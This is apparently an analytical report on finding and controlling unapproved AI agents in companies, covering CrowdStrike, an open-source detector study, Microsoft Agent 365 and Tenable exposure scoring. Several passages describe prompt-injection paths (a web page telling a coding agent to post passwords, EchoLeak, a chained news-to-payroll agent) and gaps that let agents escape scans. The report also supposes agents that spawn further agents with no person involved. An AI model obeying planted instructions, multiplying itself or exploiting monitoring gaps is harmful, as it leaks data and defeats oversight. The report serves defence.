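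Some of CrowdStrike's features came later or are still missing. Its launch post (CrowdStrike, 2026) described the AI gateway, a central checkpoint for traffic to AI models, as "pre-beta". In November, CrowdStrike's *Watch the Fal.Con Europe keynotes* announced a kill switch that uses the gateway to cut off access to chosen models. The launch post listed Linux among the supported systems, but the press release named only Windows and macOS, and in late November the product page still listed Linux, cloud workloads and managed AI platforms as "coming soon". A company with agents on Linux servers should check whether its inventory includes them.

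### What the 18,000 may include

CrowdStrike named Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro among the agents it found. It would not tell Columbus how many of the 17,700 agents beyond the approved 300 were shadow AI. The 17,700 figure comes from subtracting 300 from 18,000, which is valid only if both totals use the same definition of "agent". The word can mean a product, an installed copy or a running instance.

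The number of instances can be far larger than the number of applications. In March, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that its sensors had detected more than 1,800 distinct AI applications and nearly 160 million instances of them across its customers, an average of about 89,000 instances per application. If a company approves Claude Code for 300 engineers and then finds it on 900 laptops, 600 of those installations are unapproved even though the product itself is approved.

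The count also depends on whether idle software is included. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, scanned Canale's workstation and found traces of eight AI tools. Three were running, two were installed but not running, and three had been uninstalled, leaving only folders behind. A scan with administrator rights found two more background services, which ran even when nobody was using their applications. That one computer could count as three, five, eight or ten agents. A company with 6,000 computers like it would have 18,000 running agents from three products.

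CrowdStrike uses the terms loosely. BizTech Magazine's *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, on mapping a company's "entire AI agent fleet, known as shadow AI", which would make approved agents shadow AI too. Columbus also reports CrowdStrike's estimate of roughly 90 agents per employee, which the company attributed to outside research it did not identify. At that ratio, 18,000 agents would belong to 200 employees, far too few for a Fortune 500 company. The estimate may include agents that do not run on endpoints, or it may not fit this customer.

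The gap between 18,000 and 300 is still good evidence that the customer's approval records had fallen far behind what was on its machines. It is weaker evidence of danger, because a dormant coding assistant and an agent with access to a production database count equally in the total.

### A test with behavioural twins

Commercial agents are easier to find because they have names, installers and publishers' signatures. But an employee can write a working agent in a few dozen lines of Python, and a software inventory will show only that Python is installed. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program, to look for both kinds, and tested it on the same workstation on 9 November 2026.

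The researchers wrote 12 synthetic agents that left the traces of real ones but did no real work. Most kept a connection open to a real AI service, contacted it every five seconds with an invalid key, and sent a harmless command to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. One used a model server on the workstation, one controlled a browser, and one was active only intermittently. The test also included nine harmless workloads and three AI components that are not agents by themselves, such as an MCP server with no model connected to it.

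Three of the harmless workloads were behavioural twins, programs identical to an agent except that they connect to a service unrelated to AI. One twin used the same shell and timing as the agent but contacted the public index of Python packages instead of Anthropic's API.

Canale and Soulis compared Agent Detector with three simpler rules. They ran every program five times and counted it as detected if most runs flagged it.

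| Method | Agents detected, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | AI components flagged, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the file names of known AI products | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag a script-running program, such as Python, that has an encrypted web connection and starts a shell | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Flag any program that has an encrypted web connection and starts a shell | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

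Both behaviour-only rules flagged all three twins, which are harmless programs that behave the same way as an agent. Canale and Soulis write the traces of a program *p* as a pair, *x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))*, where *β* is behaviour, such as which processes the program starts and when it connects, and *ι* is identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. An agent *a* and its twin *b* have the same behaviour, *β(a) = β(b)*, but different identities, *ι(a) ≠ ι(b)*. A rule *f* that uses only behaviour must give *f(a) = f(b)*, so it either misses the agent or flags the twin.

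The researchers call this statement trivial, but it matters in practice because ordinary developer tools are nearly twins. The fourth harmless workload that both rules flagged was *npm install*, which developers constantly use to download packages and run their set-up scripts. Elsewhere on the workstation, the broader rule flagged the VS Code editor and the program that draws the Windows desktop.

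Agent Detector separated agents from twins by identifying the remote service. Windows keeps a record, the DNS cache, of the names it has recently looked up and their addresses, so the detector can often identify the service at the other end of a connection. Anthropic also publishes a range of addresses reserved for its API. When Agent Detector finds a program connected to an AI service, it checks whether the program also starts a shell. It did not match any of the three twins to an AI service. It could match a harmless program by mistake if the program connected to an address that an AI service shares with unrelated websites, because the cache covers the whole computer and does not record which program looked up a name. This did not happen in the test, but few of the harmless workloads used such addresses.

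The detector needed other evidence to find agents that did not connect to a recognised service. It identified the one with a local model by the port its server used. It identified another, which sent its requests through an unfamiliar intermediary, by the setting that redirected them. None of the 12 agents matched a known product, so every detection relied on general rules like these.

Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability. One earlier version flagged a harmless workload, and another missed every agent whose AI service shared its addresses with unrelated websites. The researchers fixed both faults and retested on the same programs, so the results show that the fixes worked, but they don't show how well the detector would perform on new cases. It detected two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and it found 11 of the 12 when the researchers repeated the test with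 administrator rights. With only 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 74% to 100%, compared with 43% to 95% for the narrower behavioural rule.

Canale and Soulis tested only two simple rules, so their test does not rule out a better behavioural detector. For example, a model's reply arrives in a stream of small pieces, and a rule that recognised this pattern might tell an agent from ordinary automation.

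### How long an agent stays visible

Agent Detector scanned each synthetic agent within seconds of its start, when the evidence was freshest, but in normal use it scans once an hour. Many AI services sit behind delivery networks that also serve unrelated sites, so an IP address alone is weak evidence that an agent is using a particular service. Windows keeps the domain name for only one to five minutes after a lookup, and an agent that keeps its connection open doesn't need to look it up again. In a separate test with four such services, Agent Detector could not identify any of the connections after 295 seconds, although all of them were still open. An hourly scan would usually miss these agents.

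Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a virtual machine on the workstation, and one that used an AI service missing from its catalogue. The catalogue needs constant updating because vendors rename products, move folders and add addresses. While writing the paper, the researchers found that an earlier edition of the catalogue lacked one of Anthropic's published address ranges.

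Whether a scan detects an agent that connects intermittently depends on chance. One synthetic agent contacted its AI service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random intervals and detected it 15 times, or 38%.

Suppose, to simplify, that each scan has a one-in-three chance of detecting such an agent. If five scans are independent, there is a (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, chance that all of them miss it, and so about an 87% chance that at least one finds it. The measured detection rate of 38% would raise that to about 90%. But that measurement is rough, and its 95% confidence interval of 23% to 54% gives a five-scan detection chance between 73% and 98%.

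Real scans may not be independent. In the administrator runs, Agent Detector scanned the intermittent agent 15 times and missed it every time. If the scans were independent and each had a one-in-three chance of detecting the agent, that would happen in only about one of every 440 sets of 15 scans. The researchers attributed the misses to timing, because the scans and the agent's calls were both so regular that each run scanned the agent at nearly the same points in its cycle. In a company, an agent that runs for ten minutes at half past every hour would escape every scan made on the hour. Scanning at random times would fix this.

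Random timing would not help with agents that the scanner can never recognise. If a third of a company's agents are always detectable and the rest never are, five scans find the same third as one scan. The one-in-three chance also applies only while the agent is working. If the agent works for one hour a day, only one hourly scan a day can find it, and reaching an 87% chance of finding it takes five working days instead of five hours.

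Recording events continuously would catch most short-lived agents. A security tool could flag any program that looked up an AI service's domain name and then started a shell, even if the program had closed before the next scan. Continuous recording produces much more data to store and search than periodic scans do. CrowdStrike describes Guardian's discovery as continuous, which should be an advantage over an hourly scan, but Canale and Soulis did not test Guardian.

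### An argument that shadow agents could multiply

Canale and Soulis also argue that agents will make the broader problem of unapproved software grow faster. An employee who wanted an unapproved tool used to have to find one somebody else had built. An agent running with the employee's permissions can build one almost for free, and leave behind scripts, automations and MCP servers that nobody has approved. Some of these may be agents that create more.

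Their model calls all of these things artifacts and follows their number from month to month:

*Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ) Xₜ + ρAₜ*

*Xₜ* is the number of unapproved artifacts in month *t*, and *Aₜ* is the number of employees using an unapproved agent. Each such employee creates *ρ* artifacts a month. A share *δ* of existing artifacts disappears each month because the company removes them or people stop using them. A share *φ* of the artifacts are agents, and each agent creates *σ* new artifacts a month with no person involved.

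If *σφ* is smaller than *δ*, the total levels off at *ρN/(δ − σφ)* once all *N* employees use agents. If *σφ* is larger, artifacts reproduce faster than they disappear and the total grows exponentially.

In a hypothetical company, 1,000 people all start using agents at once, and each person creates one artifact every two months (*ρ* = 0.5). A fifth of the artifacts are agents, and each agent also creates one artifact every two months, so *σφ* = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The totals below start from zero and compare the two disappearance rates from Canale and Soulis's illustration.

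| Time | Artifacts if 5% disappear each month | Artifacts if 15% disappear each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7,960 | 4,600 |
| 2 years | 22,250 | 7,080 |
| 3 years | 47,920 | 8,420 |
| Long run | No limit | 10,000 |

In the researchers' illustration, even the limit of 10,000 is ten times the level for ordinary unapproved software. Removing artifacts faster stops the exponential growth but does not return the total to its level before agents.

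This argument uses numbers the researchers chose to illustrate the equation, and they know of no measurement of *σ*, the rate at which agents' creations create more. In the equation, growth is exponential once *σφ* exceeds *δ*, but a real company would eventually run short of computing budget, attention or useful tasks. People probably abandon a free script sooner than software they paid for, so *δ* may rise along with *ρ*.

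There is better evidence that people are adding agent tools on their own. Canale and Soulis cite a study by the security company Snyk of nearly 10,000 developers' set-ups, in which 50.8% of the developers had at least one MCP server installed. But the study counts installations and does not show that any of these tools reproduce. The model's more useful point is that a company can deliberately remove only what it has found.

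### Blocking an agent or telling its user

Guardian lets administrators choose which supported types of agent may run and blocks the others. Agent Detector shows the employee a notice that lists the tools it found, marks each as approved or not, and links to the company's policy, but it never blocks anything. The employee has to acknowledge the notice, which returns at every scan until no unapproved tools remain.

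Canale and Soulis worry that blocking will push people towards personal devices and other places the company cannot monitor. Most employees with a shadow agent are trying to get their work done and may not know that a policy exists, so a notice could well be enough for them. But a notice does not stop an agent that is already sending out credentials. Blocking seems worth the annoyance on machines that hold the keys to production systems. A block by agent type may also fail to cover a home-made script, which has no product type to block.

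Either approach involves monitoring staff. Agent Detector does not read prompts or files, but an hourly record of which tools are running shows when each person works with an agent. French law requires employers to tell staff about such monitoring beforehand, and companies with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council.

### What endpoint, network, identity and cloud discovery can find

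Each place a company can search for agents reveals a different part of the picture.

| Where the company looks | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Installed products, running programs, local models and MCP servers, and who is using them | Agents in the cloud, in virtual machines or on personal devices |
| Network | Connections to known AI services | The program behind a connection, local models, and laptops outside the company network |
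| Identity system | Applications with OAuth access, and agents with their own accounts | Agents that use a person's saved password or an API key |
| Cloud platform | Agents built on that platform, with their permissions and data | Agents on laptops or other platforms |

Network discovery compares traffic with a list of known services. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's list has more than 31,000 applications, but that discovery using it cannot detect an application missing from the list. If an approved application and an employee's script call the same AI service, their network records will look the same. Researchers have had some success identifying agents from the size and timing of encrypted messages, but that method gives a probability and does not identify the user or the program.

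Identity records would have been the most useful in the Vercel case, because Google had a record of the employee's grant to Context.ai, while an endpoint sensor might have detected only a web browser. If an OpenClaw agent on a laptop uses only local files and a personal API key, the company's identity system has no record of it, but an endpoint scan could find it.

Discovery tools can also create identity records for the agents they find. In a keynote demonstration, Guardian detected an engineer's Claude agent and registered it with CrowdStrike's new identity service without anyone enrolling it. This saves work and gives administrators an entry they can manage. But it makes the registry less useful as evidence of approval, since an agent can be listed without a person having decided to allow it.

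Agents that run on a supplier's servers leave little or nothing on the employee's machine. CrowdStrike therefore has a separate feature for discovering agents on platforms such as Salesforce Agentforce, ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft's Power Platform. It reports the agents' activity, permissions and access to data. Microsoft finds local agents by checking endpoints for a list of named products.

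Andrew Obadiaru, head of security at the testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that a company should first identify its agents and then map each one to its effective permissions. That usually means combining searches, because an endpoint scan may identify the program while the identity system records what its token can access. The records are hard to match because one coding agent can appear as a process on a laptop, a connection in the network logs and an application in the identity system. A company that added up the three lists would count that agent three times.

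## Microsoft Agent 365: from announcement to delivery

Many companies buy their identity system, endpoint security and office software from Microsoft, so Microsoft's products already hold much of the information about these companies' agents. Agent 365, which Microsoft announced on 18 November 2025, brings this information together in one inventory, where administrators can restrict or remove agents.

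Agent 365 draws on four older products. Entra manages accounts and sign-ins, Defender detects attacks, Intune manages company devices, and Purview protects sensitive data and keeps records for compliance teams. IT staff use Agent 365 through the Microsoft 365 admin center, while security staff see the same inventory in Defender and Purview.

### Promises and delivery dates

The 2025 announcement described most functions in the present tense, although only customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, could try them. It said the registry would cover shadow agents "soon". In March 2026, Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* set a release date of 1 May for Agent 365, but said some functions would still be in preview then, including Defender's and Purview's assessments of each agent's risk.

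Microsoft released Agent 365 for general use, with support, on 1 May as planned. In the announcement, Microsoft promised three functions for local agents, which run on employees' computers, all due in public preview in June. Defender would map what each agent could reach and block malicious actions as they happened, and Intune policies would limit what agents could do. The next large set of changes came in November at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference.

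| Function | Promised for | Delivered | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | 1 May 2026 | 1 May | Generally available |
| Agent identity (Entra Agent ID) | 1 May 2026 | 1 May | Generally available, with some access rules in preview at launch |
| Identities for agents on 11 partner platforms | December 2026 | Partly, from November | Preview |
| Discovery of local agents | "Soon" (November 2025) | OpenClaw on 1 May 2026, over 20 types on 2 June | Preview |
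| Links to other clouds | Preview in May 2026, general release in July | Preview on 1 May | Preview in June, unclear since |
| Context mapping (what a local agent can reach) | June 2026 | 2 June | Preview in June |
| Runtime blocking for local agents | June 2026 | 2 June | Generally available on Windows by November |
| Runtime blocking at the Agent 365 tools gateway | April 2026 | 30 April | Preview in April |
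| Intune policies for local agents | June 2026 | By November | Preview |
| Risk scoring | No date for a combined score | Separate risk flags on 1 May, combined view on 17 November | Preview |

Microsoft met most of its dates, but most of those dates were for previews. The company warns in its documentation that preview features "aren't meant for production use".

Even the general release had gaps. Microsoft listed agents that work behind the scenes with their own permissions as generally available, but *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026), published the same day, listed Conditional Access for those agents as a preview feature. Conditional Access is Entra's rules for allowing or refusing access, which can depend on an account's current risk. A company could therefore run such an agent with full support while the automatic means of cutting off its access was still in preview.

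### The June functions

On 2 June, Shteinberg (2026) announced two of the three June functions in *The next frontier in endpoint security*. The first was context mapping, in which Defender links each local agent to its device, the user's identity, its MCP servers and the cloud resources that identity can reach. In Shteinberg's example, a ChatGPT desktop app has no cloud permissions of its own but inherits those of an AWS account, which can reach stored files, virtual machines, an encryption key and another AI agent. An attacker who took over the app might reach all of them.

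The second was runtime blocking, which relies on hooks, as CrowdStrike's Guardian does for agents that support them. Microsoft describes checks on the user's prompt, on each tool call before it runs, and on the tool's response. If a coding agent opens a web page with a hidden instruction to post a file of passwords online, Defender can detect the instruction in the tool's response and stop the agent before any data leaves. In June this worked only for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent.

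Neither Shteinberg nor the documentation gives a rate of missed attacks or false alarms. The email in EchoLeak got past a Microsoft classifier built to catch the same kind of attack, so some misses are likely. Administrators can choose an audit mode, in which Defender raises an alert but lets the action continue. Microsoft recommends starting in that mode, so a company that has turned the protection on may not be blocking anything yet.

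In July, Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* still listed the protection for local agents as a public preview. By November it was generally available on Windows, according to Burgerhout's conference review, *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026). By then Defender covered six agents and extensions directly, including Claude Desktop, and four more programs, including OpenClaw, through their network traffic. In June, Shteinberg had promised support for OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex "soon", but Codex is not on Burgerhout's list.

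Shteinberg's post does not mention the third function, Intune policies that limit what agents may do, so it is unclear whether it arrived in June. Early-access customers could already use Intune in May to block common ways of running OpenClaw, and Burgerhout lists a broader set of controls as being in preview in November. With these controls, Intune marks a device with an unapproved agent as noncompliant and Conditional Access then blocks the device from company data, so an employee could lose access to their work files because of one coding assistant. At Ignite, Microsoft also announced controls that restrict a risky agent while preserving the employee's own access.

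### Partner platforms

Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November that agents on 11 outside platforms would automatically receive an Entra identity. The platforms are Salesforce Agentforce, Amazon AgentCore, Google Vertex AI, Databricks, Snowflake, Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, OpenAI, Oracle, SAP, ServiceNow and UiPath. According to the post's opening summary, agents from several of these platforms "now" get identities, but according to a later passage, support is still rolling out and will be complete in December. Microsoft does not specify which platforms already have support.

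The December deadline for this promise has not yet passed. A company that relies on one of the 11 platforms can check its registry to see whether the agents there have identities.

The links that bring outside agents into the registry have probably fallen behind schedule. In an April roadmap entry, Microsoft (2026) planned a preview in May and general availability in July. The preview arrived on time with connections to Amazon and Google, and by June the links also covered Salesforce and Databricks. In November Microsoft announced new functions for the links, by then called "connected platforms", and labelled the announcement a preview. The label might apply only to the new functions, so the links themselves could have reached general availability without much notice.

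### One agent's path through the system

Suppose a company's support team builds an agent on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI applications, to sort incoming tickets without a person involved. Bedrock has its own record of the agent, but the company's administrators work mainly with Microsoft's tools.

An administrator first has to connect the two. Under Microsoft's June instructions, the administrator creates an access key in AWS, enters it in the Microsoft 365 admin center and presses a button to sync. The ticket agent then appears in the registry. Scheduled syncs were due in a later release, so an agent built after one manual sync would have been missing until someone ran another.

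An administrator can review the permissions and data access of a requested agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Foundry, then publish or reject it. The ticket agent does not go through this review because it may already be running when its record reaches the registry.

A full record includes the agent's publisher, platform, owner, permissions, tools and activity. Pozin and Baroudi note that some platforms supply only some of these details, so an empty field may mean only that the information was unavailable.

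Next the agent gets an Entra Agent ID, which lets administrators tell it apart from the company's staff. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains how these identities work. Each one comes from a blueprint, a template that holds the credential for every agent created from it. Agents have no credentials of their own, so when the ticket agent needs to read a mailbox, its software uses the blueprint's credential to get a token that specifies this agent. The software then exchanges that token for a second one that the mail service will accept. An agent can also have a user account, which it needs to have its own mailbox or join a Teams channel.

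The agent also needs a sponsor, a person responsible for its access. Entra has workflows to keep a sponsor assigned as staff change, and the Agent 365 dashboard prompts administrators to find owners for agents that lack one. At launch, a rule could automatically reassign ownerless agents only if they were made with Microsoft's Agent Builder, so if the ticket agent's owner left the company, an administrator would have had to choose a new one.

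Three products then assess the agent's risk. Defender looks for signs of compromise, Entra for problems with the agent's identity and sign-ins, and Purview for risky handling of data. If the ticket agent suddenly began reading thousands of contracts, Purview might flag it. At launch, administrators saw the results as separate flags. In November, Microsoft previewed "dynamic agent risk", a single, continuously updated view that appears in all three products and the admin center. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) describes controls that score each agent and reduce its access as its risk rises.

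An administrator who sees a warning can block the agent, limit who can use it or block some of its tools. Conditional Access can also block the agent automatically. But Entra can block only requests that depend on an Entra identity. The ticket agent runs in Amazon's cloud and may also have AWS permissions, so if its Entra identity were blocked, it would lose access to the company's Microsoft mail and files but might still reach the company's Amazon databases.

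Deleting the agent would be more thorough. With the AWS key, Agent 365 can delete agents from Bedrock as well as their records in the registry. Pozin and Baroudi describe deletion as the first action available for agents on outside platforms, and Microsoft said in May that starting and stopping them would come "soon". Until then, an administrator who wanted to pause the ticket agent during an investigation would presumably have had to use Amazon's console.

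### What 50 million registered agents means

Microsoft reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch. That is an average of about 250,000 a day over 200 days, so most probably entered the registry automatically, without individual review. The figure is a running total, and Microsoft does not say how many of the agents are still active.

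Some of the 50 million agents may have existed before the launch. Asböck's *Agent Registry is moving from Microsoft Entra to Agent 365* explains that the inventory moved out of Entra on 1 May and that companies had to re-register agents they had recorded through the old programming interface. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned that agents registered only through that interface would stop functioning unless they were re-registered before it closed on 15 June. If re-registered agents count as new, they raise the total without increasing the number of agents in use.

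The total also depends on what counts as one agent. In Defender's inventory, Microsoft counts each type of agent once per user per device. Someone who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop has one agent, but 1,000 engineers who each run it on one laptop have 1,000. A few popular coding tools could make up a large share of the 50 million if that figure includes local agents. Otherwise, it leaves out many of the agents that companies know least about.

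Registration does not make an agent safe, as EchoLeak showed with an approved product.

It is also impossible to tell from the 50 million figure how many agents remain unregistered. A company with 300 registered agents may run only those 300, or it may run 18,000, the number CrowdStrike reported for one customer. Microsoft describes the registry as an inventory of all agents operating in an organisation. It can be complete only if discovery finds every agent, and Defender's list of supported products would not include an employee's home-made script.

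A registry is still a sensible place to start. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten people who work on AI governance, and nearly all agreed that companies first need a record of which agents exist, who owns them and where they run. One interviewee, who worked in healthcare, described a risk that a list of owners would not remove. If a colleague with access to patients' health records creates an agent and shares it, people without that access can get the records by asking the agent.

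Agent 365 can help security staff find some agents of this kind by letting them search its logs for agents whose MCP tools run on their maker's credentials. This function was in preview at launch. Staff still have to run the search and decide whether each agent needs that access.

### Limits by operating system, platform and licence

Microsoft's sources differ on which computers its local discovery covers. Shteinberg lists Windows and macOS, the product documentation mentions only Windows, and neither includes Linux. The runtime protection that became generally available in November is for Windows, so Defender may not block attacks on coding agents that run on Macs.

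Coverage also varies by platform. Microsoft provides a core set of Defender functions for all agents in Agent 365 and extended functions only for supported platforms, including Copilot Studio and Foundry. At launch, Defender checked agents built with those two tools for excessive permissions and misconfigurations. The ticket agent on Bedrock could therefore have been in the registry without getting this check.

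Microsoft's own platforms have tended to get protection first. In late 2025, Microsoft was blocking unsafe tool calls by Copilot Studio agents in real time, with similar detections for Foundry due later. On 30 April 2026, blocking entered preview for agents that use the Agent 365 tools gateway, a checkpoint between agents and their tools (Microsoft, 2026). In June, Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* reported that Purview's data protection for coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw would be available in preview.

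Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month, or $180,000 a year for 1,000 people. Each licence covers a person who manages or sponsors agents or has agents work on their behalf. Because pricing is per person, registering another agent need not cost more, which removes one reason to leave agents unregistered. But a company that does not know which employees use agents cannot easily work out how many licences it needs.

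Some functions require other licences. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026) reported in June that discovering and protecting local agents would require Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 for end users. In October, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced new controls in Microsoft 365 E7 for containing risky agents. E7 is a larger package that also includes Copilot and Microsoft's advanced security products, and it costs $99 per user per month, or about $1.19 million a year for 1,000 people. Licensing is complicated enough that *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (Digital Matters, 2026) sorts the conference's announcements by required licence.

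### The control system as a target

A system that manages every agent's access is valuable to an attacker. In February 2026 the identity security company Silverfort found a serious flaw in Agent ID Administrator, a Microsoft role for people who manage agents' identities. Agent identities are a type of service principal, the kind of identity an application uses to sign in. The role should have covered only agents, but Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how someone with the role could take ownership of any application's service principal in their company.

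The owner of a service principal can add a credential to it and then sign in as that application. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user with only the agent role took over an application with the Global Administrator role, which gives control of the company's whole Entra system.

An attacker would first have needed an account with the agent role, and few companies had assigned it. But Entra's administration screen did not mark the role as privileged, so administrators might have assigned it too freely. Asböck writes that staff need this role to see all the agents with an Entra identity. A company might therefore assign it to someone who only wants to view them.

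Silverfort also examined its customers' Entra systems and found that about 99% had at least one privileged service principal an attacker could have taken over. More than half used agent identities, and almost half of those had over 100. Silverfort sells identity protection, and its customers may not be typical companies.

Silverfort reported the flaw to Microsoft on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed it on 26 March and had deployed the fix everywhere by 9 April, about three weeks before Agent 365's general release. Microsoft paid Silverfort a bounty. Silverfort does not report any real attack that used the flaw.

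The blueprint system has a weakness in its design, because an attacker who adds one credential to a blueprint could use up to 501 identities in each tenant (a single organisation's separate Entra environment). That total consists of the blueprint's own service principal, up to 250 agent identities, and the user account that each agent identity can have. An ordinary application has one service principal per tenant.

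A supplier can also use one blueprint to create agents for many customers. An attacker who took over the blueprint could sign in as those agents in every customer's tenant, much as the Drift intruders used tokens held by Salesloft. Datadog Security Labs demonstrated such an attack in June by compromising a privileged agent through another organisation's blueprint.

Because credentials are kept in the blueprint, nobody can add one directly to an individual agent identity, which blocks a method attackers use against ordinary applications. Datadog Security Labs recommends limiting who can take over a blueprint and reviewing the permissions of agents that come from other companies' blueprints.

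The damage a stolen blueprint could do depends on what its agents are allowed to access. Entra blocks agents from some powerful roles, including Global Administrator, but allows others, such as Exchange Administrator, which manages a company's email system. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) tested roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and observed no restrictions on agents. An agent could become the Owner of sensitive Azure resources.

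The links to other clouds create another target because Agent 365 has to store credentials for them. The June instructions require an AWS key that can run and delete Bedrock agents as well as list them. Anyone who stole that key could delete a company's Bedrock agents or run them for other purposes. The Databricks connection needs administrator access to the workspace, and the Salesforce connection includes permission to make requests at any time.

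In November, Microsoft previewed connections that use no stored keys, but only for supported platforms. A company that switches to them should also cancel the old keys in AWS or Google Cloud.

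## Tenable One and Zenity: assessing agents by what they can reach

A registry can list thousands of agents without making clear which ones a security team should review first. Exposure-management products try to rank them. They collect information on each agent's identity, permissions, tools and data, combine it into paths an attacker could follow, and score those paths. Microsoft's risk levels are based largely on suspicious behaviour, but an exposure score depends on what an agent could do, even if it has never done anything wrong.

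Tenable, best known for the vulnerability scanner Nessus, assesses agents by what they can reach in Tenable One AI Exposure. Zenity, which specialises in securing AI agents, reviews how agents are configured and monitors them as they run. Wiz uses a similar approach for cloud systems, ranking a server that is open to the internet, has a known flaw and can read sensitive data above one that only has the flaw.

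### What Tenable records about an agent

When Tenable (2026) released AI Exposure for general use on 27 January, it promised continuous discovery of AI across applications, endpoints, cloud workloads, agents and browser plug-ins. But its documentation lists only two data sources, ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot Studio, and describes them as the complete scope its main platform supports. A coding agent on a laptop or a Salesforce agent would not enter the inventory through either source.

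Part of the gap exists because the launch post describes the whole Tenable One platform, which includes other products that scan computers and cloud accounts. AI Exposure is a paid add-on to that platform. In March, Tenable (2026) added Amazon Bedrock, Amazon SageMaker and two of Microsoft's Azure AI services to its attack path analysis, so the platform covers some AI systems outside the two listed sources.

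For each agent, Tenable's *Agents* lists the owner, the application it belongs to, its tools, its access level (such as internet-facing) and its "knowledge", meaning the files and links it can consult. The Tenable (2026) user guide defines a finding as a single observation, such as an agent having sensitive data in its knowledge. It defines an issue as a problem somebody should fix, such as an agent that has sensitive data and is also open to the web, a combination that already forms a short attack path. An administrator can respond by deleting the agent or isolating it from the internet and the wider organisation, and either action takes effect in ChatGPT itself.

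Much of the product monitors conversations rather than what agents can reach. Its rules flag credit card numbers in prompts, text encoded to get past filters, and staff relying on AI for hiring decisions. Customers can change the severity of each rule, so two companies may rate the same event differently.

### How the scores work

Tenable's platform gives each asset an exposure score from 0 to 1,000, and Tenable classes anything from 650 up as high. Tenable says the score for most assets combines how dangerous the asset's vulnerabilities are with how important the asset is to the business. It scores agents with a separate calculation, which it says accounts for "the specific risk factors of AI infrastructure". That description does not include the formula, so a customer cannot use it to check why one agent scored 700 and another 400.

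The platform also ranks attack paths. Tenable's *Attack Path* defines a top attack path as one that runs from a valid starting point to a critical asset. Valid starting points are external assets, workstations, ordinary user accounts and the group that contains everyone. Critical assets include administrators who control the company's Windows accounts, anything rated at least 7 out of 10 for importance, and cloud resources labelled as sensitive.

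The default list of starting points does not include AI agents. A path like EchoLeak's, which began with a stranger's email to an assistant, does not fit that list well. Customers can build queries with different starting points, but they would have to think of the path first.

In Tenable's *Top Attack Paths*, a path's priority depends on the relative number of attack paths to critical assets. Tenable also uses the number of paths to estimate how likely a technique is. This method resembles the count of input-to-action paths in the first section. The number of paths measures opportunities, but attackers may still use a step that appears in two paths and ignore one that appears in 500.

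The count is more useful for finding choke points, the steps that many paths share. Removing one such step breaks all the paths that need it. Since May, whenever a customer has marked one technique in a path as done, Tenable has marked the whole path as prevented and hidden it from the default view. A mistaken mark could hide a path that still works.

Scores and counts can also change when nothing in the company has changed. In February Tenable stopped mapping vulnerabilities that had no verified exploit and told customers to expect fewer paths. In July it replaced its scoring models and warned that asset scores might change. Both changes may well be improvements, but a manager who saw reported exposure fall in those months could easily give the security team credit by mistake.

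On 15 October Tenable released Adversary View, in which an AI model builds a graph from a customer's existing scans and returns ranked paths, with evidence for each step. Because it relies on those scans, it needs no new sensors but has no direct evidence of connections they missed.

### One missing connection

Tenable's *Mastering agentic AI security through exposure management* describes a hypothetical Copilot Studio agent that summarises web pages and can interact with a Bedrock agent that runs critical cloud processes. Neither agent looks alarming on its own, but a web page with hidden instructions could affect those processes. Tenable's platform covers both Copilot Studio and Bedrock, but it would connect these two agents only if the data from Copilot Studio or Bedrock includes the link.

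This example and its formula are invented. A company scores each agent from 1 to 5 on how easily outsiders can get text to it (reachability), how much it can change (privilege), and how sensitive its data is. It then multiplies the three scores.

| Agent | Reachability | Privilege | Data sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent, which answers a public web form | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 |
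| Payroll agent, which only HR staff can use | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| News agent, which summarises web pages | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The team plans to start with the support agent. The team doesn't know that an employee has let the news agent send requests to the payroll agent so that payroll staff can get summaries of tax news.

A stranger's web page can now influence the payroll agent through the news agent, which raises the payroll agent's reachability from 1 to 5 and its score to 5 × 4 × 5 = 100. The news agent can now trigger any action the payroll agent can take, so it also scores 100. The support agent still scores 45 but falls from first place to last.

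| Agent | Score without the connection | Score with it | Score with a discount for the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Payroll agent | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| News agent | 5 | 100 | 50 |

The last column halves the scores because an instruction may not get through two models in a row. Both agents still score higher than the support agent. The easiest fix is to remove the connection, which returns both agents to their old scores.

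The ranking also depends on the reviewer's judgement. If a reviewer gave the payroll agent a 3 for reachability because any employee can type into a leave request, the agent would score 60 and rank first even without the hidden connection.

The Drift thefts exploited a real connection of this kind, which customers' own scans did not cover.

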